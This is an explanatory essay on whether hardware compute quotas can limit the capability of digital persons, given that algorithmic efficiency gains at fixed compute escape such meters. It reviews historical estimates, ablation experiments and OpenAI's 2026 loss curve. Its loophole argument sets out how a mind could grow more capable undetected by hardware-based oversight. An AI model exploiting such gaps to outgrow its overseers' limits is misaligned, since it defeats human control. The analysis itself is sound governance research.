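# Algorithmic self-improvement on a fixed compute budget, and whether hardware quotas can limit a mind's capability

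## What a hardware quota limits and what it leaves open

A digital person is a mind that runs as software on a computer and that society treats as a person. One kind is the emulated human brain, or upload, which simulates a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as that person would. The other is an artificial intelligence built on engineering principles, which need not resemble a human psychologically, as Sotala noted in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). Holden Karnofsky uses the term for both emulations and digital "descendants" of humans, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *digital person*, and he holds that such people would have the same moral standing as anyone else. Both kinds are still hypothetical as members of a society.

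A society with digital members might worry about gaps in ability, since a digital person, unlike a human, can move to a larger computer. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, take subjective time to be proportional to computing speed, so a mind on a machine twice as fast lives two days in one. Sotala calculated that even a mind running 10% faster than its peers gains more than a month every year. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* raises the question of how the law would cope with legal persons who think some ten million times faster than humans, for whom a subjective century would pass in about five minutes. Bostrom and Shulman expect that some rights will need adapting for minds with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance law restricts the speech of billionaires. They also think society will need to be able to govern what runs on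 any machine that can house a digital mind. Rationing hardware is the obvious tool because hardware, unlike software, is physical and countable.

### Four ways to write the quota

A hardware quota is a legal limit on the computing resources a mind may use. Lawmakers could base it on a measure such as operations per second, total operations, memory or energy, and each choice would leave different things unrestricted.

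The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a limit of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s on the running of any AI system. Aguirre proposed it for superintelligent AI, not digital citizens, but the same unit can be used for both. Such a limit caps how fast a mind thinks but not how long it thinks. A year contains 8,760 hours, so a mind that cannot finish a calculation within an hour can perform 8,760 times as many operations on it over a year without exceeding its rate.

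A quota on FLOP/s also doesn't limit how a mind arranges its operations. One processor that is a hundred times as fast as an ordinary one speeds up any task a hundredfold. A hundred ordinary processors use the same FLOP/s but speed up only the work that can run in parallel. Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, gives a speedup of $1/((1-f)+f/n)$ on $n$ processors when a fraction $f$ of the task can run in parallel. With $f = 0.9$ and $n = 100$, the speedup is about 9.

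More important, a rate limit does not determine how many operations a thought takes. In the estimates Sotala collected, running an upload in real time takes between $10^{18}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP/s, while one estimate for a human-level mind is as low as $10^{11}$. Under a cap of $10^{20}$, an upload at the top of that range would think 100,000 times slower than a human, and a mind that needed only $10^{11}$ would have a billion times the computing power it needed. Some of this spread comes from ignorance about brains, but some reflects a real difference in requirements, because the designer of an AI may use any algorithm that works, while an upload has to follow the biology.

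A limit on total operations constrains minds that could get around a rate limit by running for longer. Keep the Future Human pairs its rate limit with a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP on everything that goes into an AI model's output. Its *Appendixes* explain that the tally includes every earlier computation that could have affected the output, including the training of any other model that supplied data, and stops only where a human has significantly changed the input. If the same rule applied to a person, the tally would never reset, because every thought depends on memories of earlier thoughts. Someone running at $10^{18}$ FLOP/s would exhaust the allowance in about 32 years, and someone running at the full permitted rate would exhaust it in 116 days. A lifetime total would therefore limit a person's lifespan. A humane legislature would presumably renew the allowance each year, which would limit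 average speed instead and let people save up operations to use in a burst.

A memory quota limits how much a mind can hold at one time, but does much less to limit how long a chain of reasoning it can carry out. Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that any computation of $t$ steps on a multitape Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes on several tapes) can run in an amount of memory proportional to $\sqrt{t \log t}$. For a trillion steps, that is about six million cells, up to a constant factor. The method breaks the computation into blocks and recomputes earlier blocks when it needs them, instead of storing their results. A mind short of memory can therefore compensate by taking more time. The theorem does not yet cover every machine with ordinary random-access memory, and it concerns only working space. A mind still needs memory to store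 what it knows, so a memory quota restricts knowledge more directly than reasoning.

An energy quota is the easiest to enforce, because an electricity meter is enough, but it is probably the least effective at limiting capability. A mind allowed one kilowatt gets $10^{15}$ FLOP/s on chips that perform $10^{12}$ operations per joule, and twice that on chips that are twice as efficient. Its ability can therefore rise through better chips as well as better algorithms.

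A careful law would combine several of these units and also limit copying, since a quota per mind doesn't stop one mind from being copied a thousand times. But all of these limits apply to physical resources, and none limits how much thinking a mind gets out of each operation. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called restrictions such as slow hardware and reduced memory "stunting". IEET summarises the dilemma he saw in them as follows. An AI that is stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, but one that isn't stunted enough overcomes the handicap.

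### Effective compute

What the quota leaves free is algorithmic efficiency: how much ability a method yields per unit of compute, meaning computation spent. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write it as a function. Performance is $p = f(b)$, where $b$ is the compute budget, and progress in algorithms means that next year's $f$ gives a higher $p$ for the same $b$. A common simplification replaces the function with a single multiplier. Pick a reference date, set efficiency on that date to 1, and let $A$ stand for the efficiency reached since. Then

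$$E = A \times C$$

where $C$ is physical compute and $E$ is effective compute, the amount that would have bought the same ability at the reference date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 article by Anson Ho, explains the term in the same way. A hardware quota fixes $C$. It leaves $A$ free, and therefore $E$ as well.

Suppose the quota is 100 units of compute and $A$ starts at 1, so $E = 100$. Now suppose a new method is ten times as efficient. A mind that adopts it can do everything it did before with 10 units and give back the other 90. Or it can keep using all 100, which raises $E$ to 1,000 and gives it an ability that the old method could reach only with ten times the quota. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. The access effect matters for the spread of dangerous AI because it brings a given model within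 reach of smaller developers. The performance effect matters more for a mind already under a quota, because its ability rises while its usage stays at 100 units.

The effect of an equal quota depends largely on who gets the new method. If every digital person gets it at once, the quota still keeps them equal, though at a higher level of capability. If one of them keeps it private, the quota neither keeps them equal nor caps their capability.

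Researchers measure changes in $A$ with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance. An innovation that halves the requirement has a gain of 2, to take the example in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a recipe, which in general form goes like this:

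1. Train a model with compute $C$ by the old method, as efficiently as that method allows, and measure its performance $p$.
2. Train a model with the same $C$ by the new method and measure its performance $p^*$.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that the old method would need to reach $p^*$.
4. The gain is $C'/C$.

The recipe starts from a fixed budget, just as a mind under a quota does. In the example above, $C$ is 100, $C'$ is 1,000 and the gain is 10.

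A gain of 10 makes a mind as able as it would be with ten times the compute, which is different from making it ten times as able. How much that helps varies from task to task. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark, a standardised test, need not be as useful overall as five times the compute, because many improvements are narrow. Learning to use a calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic and not much else. So $A$ is a different number for each kind of task. It can also vary with the amount of compute, which is why *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes the gain as a function of $C$. Such a scale-dependent gain usually grows with compute, so it may be of little use to a mind with a small quota.

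### Training, running and learning

AI developers use compute in two stages, and efficiency can improve in either. Training produces a model, and inference is the computation the finished model performs each time someone uses it. An improvement may need little compute in one stage and a lot in the other. Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, and found that the extra training typically took less than 1% of the original compute. Teaching one model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine took about 0.1% and did not increase the compute needed to run it. Prompting a model to reason step by step took no training, but each answer used about ten times as much compute.

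A quota on operations per second does not affect the gain from tool use, which raises ability without increasing running compute. Step-by-step reasoning gave a compute-equivalent gain above 9 on many benchmarks, but that gain is measured in training compute, and a mind at its rate limit would wait about ten times as long for each better answer. Gains measured in training compute therefore do not translate directly into gains in ability when the law restricts a mind's running compute.

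A digital person's computing would not divide neatly into training and running. An upload never had a training run, because it learned during a biological childhood. Nearly all its compute goes on running, and it would benefit most from a way to simulate the same neurons with fewer operations, which would free the rest for faster thought. An AI person might use most of its quota to run and the rest to retrain itself or train a successor, so a law that metered only running would leave some of its compute uncounted.

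A digital person who studies law for five years becomes more capable on the same hardware, and hardly anyone who favours a quota wants to forbid such ordinary learning. An efficiency-driven enhancement is a rise in capability that comes from better algorithms, not more hardware. It changes a mind's machinery, while learning adds knowledge and skill through the machinery the mind already has. Sotala gives examples: an AI reads a paper describing a better version of an algorithm it uses and swaps the new one in, or an upload alters its emulated neurons to mimic a drug or an operation.

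The border between algorithmic improvement and ordinary learning is blurry. A child who learns long multiplication has acquired an algorithm, and good study habits make every later hour of work more productive. Measurements of machine-learning progress also mix the two. Epoch AI counts better training data as software progress alongside better algorithms, and suggests that data may account for most of that progress. For a person, better data looks a lot like better teaching, so some of the measured rise in $A$ would count as education in a digital person.

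### The loophole argument

The case against relying on a hardware quota has six premises, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. A mind's capability depends on its algorithms as well as its hardware. The test is to compare different methods on equal compute. Sotala went further and suggested that a mind able to design specialised modules for itself might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain with no hardware advantage.
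2. Gains in algorithmic efficiency have been large. Here the evidence is historical: how much compute the AI models of successive years needed to reach the same score.
3. Those gains are available at fixed compute. History cannot settle this, because developers were enlarging their computers while they improved their methods. It takes controlled experiments that change the method and hold the compute constant.
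4. A mind under the quota can find such gains and apply them to itself. Experiments in which AI systems improve training code bear on the finding, and economic models of research bear on whether one discovery helps to pay for the next.
5. Much room for improvement remains. The evidence is theoretical work on what a fixed machine can do, and comparisons between AI training and human learning of the sort that Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* makes.
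6. A hardware meter does not register the gains. Existing rules that apply to AI models above a set amount of training compute offer practical experience, and research on testing and inspecting AI systems bears on whether some other instrument could do better.

A digital person can therefore become much more capable under the same hardware quota, and a regulator who monitors only hardware use will not know.

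A hardware quota measures $C$, so it misses algorithmic improvements, which change $A$. Keep the Future Human, which advocates compute caps, concedes that better algorithms may force the caps lower or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. The main dispute is about how much $A$ can rise at fixed compute. A quota remains a serviceable limit, with some slack, if $A$ can only double, but it limits very little if $A$ can rise a thousandfold.

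The premise most particular to digital persons is that they can find and apply the gains. An upload may be unable to redesign itself because, as Sotala points out, nobody may fully understand the human brain by the time uploading becomes possible. An AI person with access to its own source code and design documents would have a much easier time. But neither has to find the gains alone. A laboratory with a large data centre and no quota can find a better method and publish it, and the mind under the quota then needs only enough compute to install it.

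## Estimates from the historical record of AI models

The evidence for large efficiency gains comes mostly from existing AI models, which developers hardly ever built to measure efficiency. A new model usually combined better methods, more compute and different training data, so to estimate how fast $A$ has risen, analysts must first work out how much of the improvement the extra compute would have produced by itself. They attribute the rest to algorithms.

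### Fitting a formula to a decade of models

The simplest approach is to pick a score and measure how little compute later models need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt popular open-source models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that they found much faster progress in machine translation. A 2017 transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, or nearly fourfold less a year. These systems are tiny by today's standards and the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed how much the rate depends on the task.

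Rebuilding old models is laborious, and it works only where models from many years have reached the same target. *Algorithmic progress in language models* instead used statistics on a dataset of about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores from around 200 papers and 25 new evaluations. Each score is the model's loss (how badly it predicts the text) on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

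The researchers started from a known scaling law, an equation that relates loss to the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), $D$ is the amount of training text, and $L_0$ is the loss that no amount of either can remove. The other letters are constants. A bigger model shrinks the second term and more text shrinks the third. To bring in the date, the researchers replaced $N$ and $D$ with effective quantities that grow from a reference year $Y_0$:

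$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

Two models with the same $N$ and $D$ but different dates now have different predicted losses, and the growth rates $g_N$ and $g_D$ determine the gap. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

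The researchers compared about 90 versions of this formula by testing each one on models they had left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions changes the central estimate only slightly, to 7.8 months, but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Halving every 1.5 months would be a 256-fold gain each year. The range of 5 to 14 months in the paper's abstract understates the uncertainty because it assumes that one version of the formula is correct.

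Versions in which the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change over time fitted almost as well. Changes in the exponents are scale-dependent gains, meaning that their size depends on the amount of compute. The preferred version has only scale-independent gains, which are the same size at every amount of compute, so a mind with a small quota would get them in full. The historical data cannot clearly distinguish the two kinds of gain, although the difference matters a great deal to a mind whose compute never grows.

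Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. But no direct comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the total. They found no compelling evidence that someone could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one by applying every modern innovation, which is roughly what a mind under a tight quota would have to do. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms, so a hardware quota in those years would have blocked most of the progress.

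The formula also assumes, questionably, that every laboratory had equally good methods on any given date, an assumption Parker Whitfill criticised in 2025. If the laboratories with the best methods also raise the most money and train the largest models, an analyst who compares large and small models from the same year will attribute to compute some of the gains from better methods, and so underestimate algorithmic progress. The error can also go the other way. If small models get into the record only when their methods are unusually good, the analyst will underestimate the value of compute and overestimate algorithmic progress.

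According to an Epoch AI article, Whitfill's argument allows for a growth rate up to nine times slower than the published one, which would make the halving time more than six years instead of about eight months. Anson Ho, a lead author of the original estimate, accepts in the article that this could be a devastating rebuttal. Adding more models of the same kind to the data would not fix the problem, because the bias comes from which laboratories build which models.

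### Why later estimates are higher

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which has since become much more important and which loss on Wikipedia articles would not capture well. Later researchers have mostly turned to benchmarks, but each benchmark works only for a limited range of models. A test hard enough to distinguish between this year's models can't distinguish between models from five years ago, which all score near zero.

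Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model with ability $\theta_m$ gets the following score on a benchmark of difficulty $d_b$:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(s_b(\theta_m - d_b)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and $s_b$ determines how steep it is for that benchmark. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The fit doesn't use dates or compute, so the researchers could add them afterwards to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given ability had fallen. Their rates were higher than the 2024 estimate, though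 broadly consistent with it. One likely reason they were higher is that benchmark scores also reflect post-training.

A single number for a model's ability leaves out some differences across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one involving images.

All of these estimates concern training, whereas a quota on operations per second restricts running a model. *Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, is the most relevant work on running, and examines how the price of AI performance has fallen. Prices fall because algorithms improve, but also because hardware gets cheaper and sellers compete. The researchers divided out the fall in hardware prices and considered only open models to control for competition. The remaining fall in price was about threefold a year, as quoted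 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

That is very close to the 2.7-fold a year for pretraining, but the two numbers measure different things and the agreement may be partly luck. Some of the fall in running costs also comes from using more compute in training. A developer can train a smaller model for longer so that it matches a larger one but takes less compute to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put this overtraining at up to 100 times the amount that would be best if only training compute mattered. This is worthwhile for a developer who serves millions of users, but a digital person whose quota covers both learning and thinking would mostly be moving compute from one use to the other.

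A much higher estimate comes from an analysis of models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The analyst took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, the analyst identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how fast the minimum compute fell. The median reduction was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by how much the analyst trusted each line was nearly 60-fold.

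One critic objected that the result rested on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people think their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make almost any later model look like a great advance. The analyst recalculated without them. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic conceded the point. But the results were still too scattered to support a precise number. The rates for individual scores ranged from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, and three of the lines went through only two models each. The analyst's estimate for the following year was about 20-fold, with a wide 80% interval of 2 to 200.

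The estimate also measures how quickly followers catch up with a level that someone else has already reached, rather than how quickly a leader reaches a new one. A follower knows that the target is possible and can often train on the leader's output. Many of the later models also reason at length before answering, which saves training compute but uses more compute for each answer.

Epoch AI collected the published pretraining estimates, whose error bars ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. One of the more convincing pieces of evidence is that gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 yet does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho derives a gain of two- to fivefold a year from this and related models.

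Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones while a quota stays in force. If a legislature left a quota unchanged for ten years, a threefold yearly gain would multiply effective compute by about 59,000, while the slowest rate that Whitfill's argument allows would only triple it. The historical record is more consistent with the faster rates, but it does not rule out the slow one.

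### Better data and stronger teachers

A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, which is almost six years older. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are. Part of the explanation may be that a few innovations give much larger gains at larger scales, as ablation experiments at MIT suggest. Data is another part, since developers used to train on raw web pages and now filter those pages heavily and add a great deal of text written by other AI models.

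The formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* cannot separate better learning methods from better training text. If a model reaches the same loss with half the text, $D_{\text{eff}}$ doubles whichever of the two is responsible.

Patel and Han measured the gains from better data and better recipes separately. They took published recipes for building models and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

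For a mind that has only its own hardware and whatever text it already holds, the 3.7 is the safer number, and over six years it is fairly modest. How much of the other 12-fold such a mind could get depends on where the better data comes from:

- Some of it comes from filtering. A mind can reread its own library more selectively, although it may have to spend compute on finding out which texts help.
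- Some of it comes from collecting more text. The 2019 collection held only about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while later ones draw on the whole internet. A mind cut off from the network cannot do the same.
- Text written by stronger models requires a stronger model to exist. In a society where everyone has the same quota, there may be no such teacher.

A model can need much less compute to train if it learns from a stronger one. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took about 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI. A quota applied to each mind separately would count only that 3%. A rule that also counts the teacher's training, like the one in Keep the Future Human, would put DistilBERT's total at 103% of BERT's compute, which eliminates the saving.

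The experiment was so small that its results may not carry over well to digital persons. An upload at the low end of the range that Sotala collected, $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, would perform $10^{19}$ operations in ten seconds. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also point out that much of the work on model design was meant to make very large training runs possible, by preventing numerical breakdowns or memory shortages. An efficiency figure measured at a small budget does not capture that benefit, but a mind under a quota would gain little from it anyway, because the quota rules out larger runs.

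### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly as a possible basis for shared safety limits. Outsiders rarely see such evidence of progress inside a leading company. OpenAI measured all the models on the same set of its own computer code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics reached about 0.76.

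The evaluation organisation METR then fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models in the record (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is seven times as fast. This does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's algorithms also began to improve seven times as fast.

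The curve cannot show that, because loss depends on effective compute, the product $A \times C$. Suppose the old methods would have needed 100 times the compute to reach some lower loss. OpenAI could have reached it with 100 times the compute and no better algorithms, with ten times the compute and methods ten times as efficient, or with the same compute and methods 100 times as efficient. All three give the same point on the graph. Only the last would be fully available to a mind under a hardware quota, and the first would not be available at all.

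*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026, close to the break in METR's graph, it finished a model internally named Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the research that had accumulated, and then did a series of larger runs with computing capacity that had also been waiting. The timing fits, since gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months.

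This account is partly a guess, and gw presents it as the default hypothesis. But it uses only ordinary causes, and the loss data do not contradict it. If it is right, the rise in $A$ is real but took two years to accumulate, so the steep line after February overstates the yearly rate. The rest of the fall in loss came from a larger $C$, which a quota would have prevented.

The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, which the post considers unlikely but possible. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Since the test consists of computer code, a larger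 share of code in the training data could also lower the loss without any general improvement in learning.

The flat part of the loss curve may matter more for a quota than the steep part. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but it had nearly the same pretraining loss. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's interpretation of the graph, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to models that reason before they answer. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. A mind could therefore become much more capable while its pretraining loss barely changed.

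The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. Loss fell much faster than before, but two broad indexes of capability, one of them Epoch AI's continuation of the Rosetta Stone method, showed no similar acceleration. To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

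To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs, researchers would need the training compute behind each of the 13 points, which OpenAI has not published. They would also have to train models with GPT-4's methods and the 2026 methods at the same compute, because nobody knows how either set of methods would perform on the other's budget.

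## Controlled experiments with compute held fixed

Researchers can measure how much a method helps at a given compute budget by training one model with it and another without it, keeping everything else the same. For a mind under a hardware quota, it also matters whether the result holds at other budgets. Some improvements to language models help large training runs far more than small ones, and a mind can't benefit from a gain that requires more compute than its quota allows.

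### The gain as a function of compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. The gain at compute $C$ is $f(C)$ if the old method with compute $C$ performs as well as the new method with compute $C/f(C)$. If $f$ is constant, the gain is scale-independent, so a method with a gain of 3 saves two thirds of the compute at any model size. If $f$ rises with $C$, the gain is scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method with a gain of 2 at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 1,000 at $10^{25}$ FLOP.

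The shape of $f$ follows from the scaling curves of the two methods. The part of the loss that compute can remove usually falls as a power of compute. Call that part $k_1 C^{-r_1}$ for the old method and $k_2 C^{-r_2}$ for the new one. The two methods perform equally when $k_1 C^{-r_1} = k_2 (C/f)^{-r_2}$, and solving for $f$ gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/r_2} C^{\,1 - r_1/r_2}$$

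If the exponents are equal, $f$ does not depend on $C$. If the new method has the larger exponent, $f$ rises with $C$ for as long as the power laws hold. An experimenter therefore has to train both methods at several sizes, because a comparison at one size gives only one point on the curve.

A rising $f$ doesn't by itself make a quota effective. With the method in Forethought's example, a mind limited to $10^{15}$ FLOP gains a factor of about 2 and a mind limited to $10^{25}$ FLOP gains a factor of about 1,000, both without more hardware. The quota only prevents the larger gains that more compute would bring, so its effect depends heavily on how high the legislature sets it.

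### Taking a Transformer apart

The MIT researchers began with ablation, which tests how much a component contributes by removing it. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with its older version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. They also retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, because the wrong learning rate would make an old component look worse than it is.

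Most components made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalising the signals before each layer's computation instead of after it. The Adam optimiser, a rule for adjusting the parameters, gave a gain of 1.67-fold over an older rule (1.87-fold in the first version of the paper). Rotary position encoding, which marks word order, gave a gain of 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. Changing the learning-rate schedule affected the result by less than 5%. The papers that first proposed such components generally reported larger gains than later comparisons did.

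The gains also don't multiply. Multiplying the separate results for four old components predicted a 3.55-fold difference in efficiency, but when the researchers put all four back at once, they measured only 1.33-fold. They then compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before the Transformer. Multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, and they measured 7.9-fold. (The paper's first version reported 16.7 and 6.3.) They explain the gap with an analogy. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so testing it in a modern car would exaggerate how much better the modern engine is.

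The 1.33-fold figure is uncertain. It comes from trend lines through models of several sizes, while the individual training runs give 2.7-fold. For the LSTM, the trend lines give 7.9-fold and the individual runs give 5.9-fold. All of these figures are still below the predictions.

Patel and Han found a similar shortfall. The gains they measured separately for data and recipes multiply to 44-fold, but when they compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 text directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 text, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. A mind that learns of ten improvements, each worth 1.5-fold by itself, should therefore expect a combined gain well below the 58-fold it would get by multiplying them.

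### Recurrent networks against Transformers

An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer compares each word directly with the words before it. The MIT researchers trained both designs in eight sizes, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 1.6 to 11.2 million for the LSTMs, and put equal effort into tuning them. They also helped the LSTM where they could, for example by removing dropout, a standard safeguard against memorising a small dataset, which lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

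The Transformer's curve was steeper. In the first version of the paper, its advantage grew from 6.3-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 26-fold at a loss of 4.4. Epoch AI estimates the compute at those two points at about $10^{15}$ and $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. The curves for the modern Transformer and the one with four old components were nearly parallel. The changes to components since 2017 somewhat reduced the compute needed for training at every size the researchers tried, while the change of architecture saved more as the models grew.

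Another scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and the text should grow in proportion, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. The MIT researchers calculated this gain instead of measuring it, by assuming that the Chinchilla rule is correct and working out how much compute a developer wastes by following the older one. The waste shrinks at first and almost disappears at around $10^{20}$ FLOP, so a mind with a quota near that level would have gained almost nothing from the correction. Beyond that point the waste grows. In the first version of the paper, it reached 3.7-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and nearly tenfold at $2 \times 10^{23}$.

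The first version extrapolates a total gain of about 6,930-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the training budget the researchers use for 2023. It attributes 725-fold to the change of architecture, 3.7-fold to the better split and 2.6-fold to everything else. The current version gives a total of 3,360-fold. The statistical estimate behind the 8-month halving time implied 22,000-fold, and the researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could account for the difference.

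### Eight years of progress at $10^{18}$ FLOP

Forethought uses the first version's figures to work out how much difference a fixed budget makes. The MIT researchers take their training budgets from Epoch AI's trend line for notable AI models, which reached about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by 2025 (the largest runs used far more). Along that rising line, the gain over an LSTM from 2017 to 2025 came to about 21,400-fold. At a budget fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the same innovations give about 155-fold. A total gain of $G$ over 96 months has a doubling time of

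$$T = \frac{96}{\log_2 G} \text{ months}$$

A 21,400-fold gain is 14.4 doublings, or one about every 7 months. The 155-fold gain at the fixed budget is 7.3 doublings, or one about every 13 months. Progress at the fixed budget was therefore roughly half as fast, but it was still nearly 1.9-fold a year.

Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer. Without it, the MIT figures leave about 1.33-fold from components and twofold from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks and use only a few of them for each word. Together these give 2.7-fold in eight years, a doubling time of more than five years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a higher estimate, with changes to the core learning algorithm contributing perhaps tenfold since 2018, on top of the Transformer.

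Even the estimate of 155-fold may be too high. The text of the paper's first version gives only 20-fold progress at $10^{18}$ FLOP, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would have brought over ten years. Over the eight years of the example, 20-fold progress would mean a doubling time of almost two years. The MIT researchers also treat mixture of experts as a twofold gain at every scale, whereas Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute, so even less of this progress may have been available to a mind with a small compute budget. Mixture-of-experts models also have to keep their idle sub-networks in memory, so a memory quota could rule them out even where a quota on operations would not.

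The measured rate also depends on the baseline. The MIT researchers imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each larger than the last. The series appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold. A legislature that lowered its quota in step with measured progress would therefore get a different schedule from each baseline.

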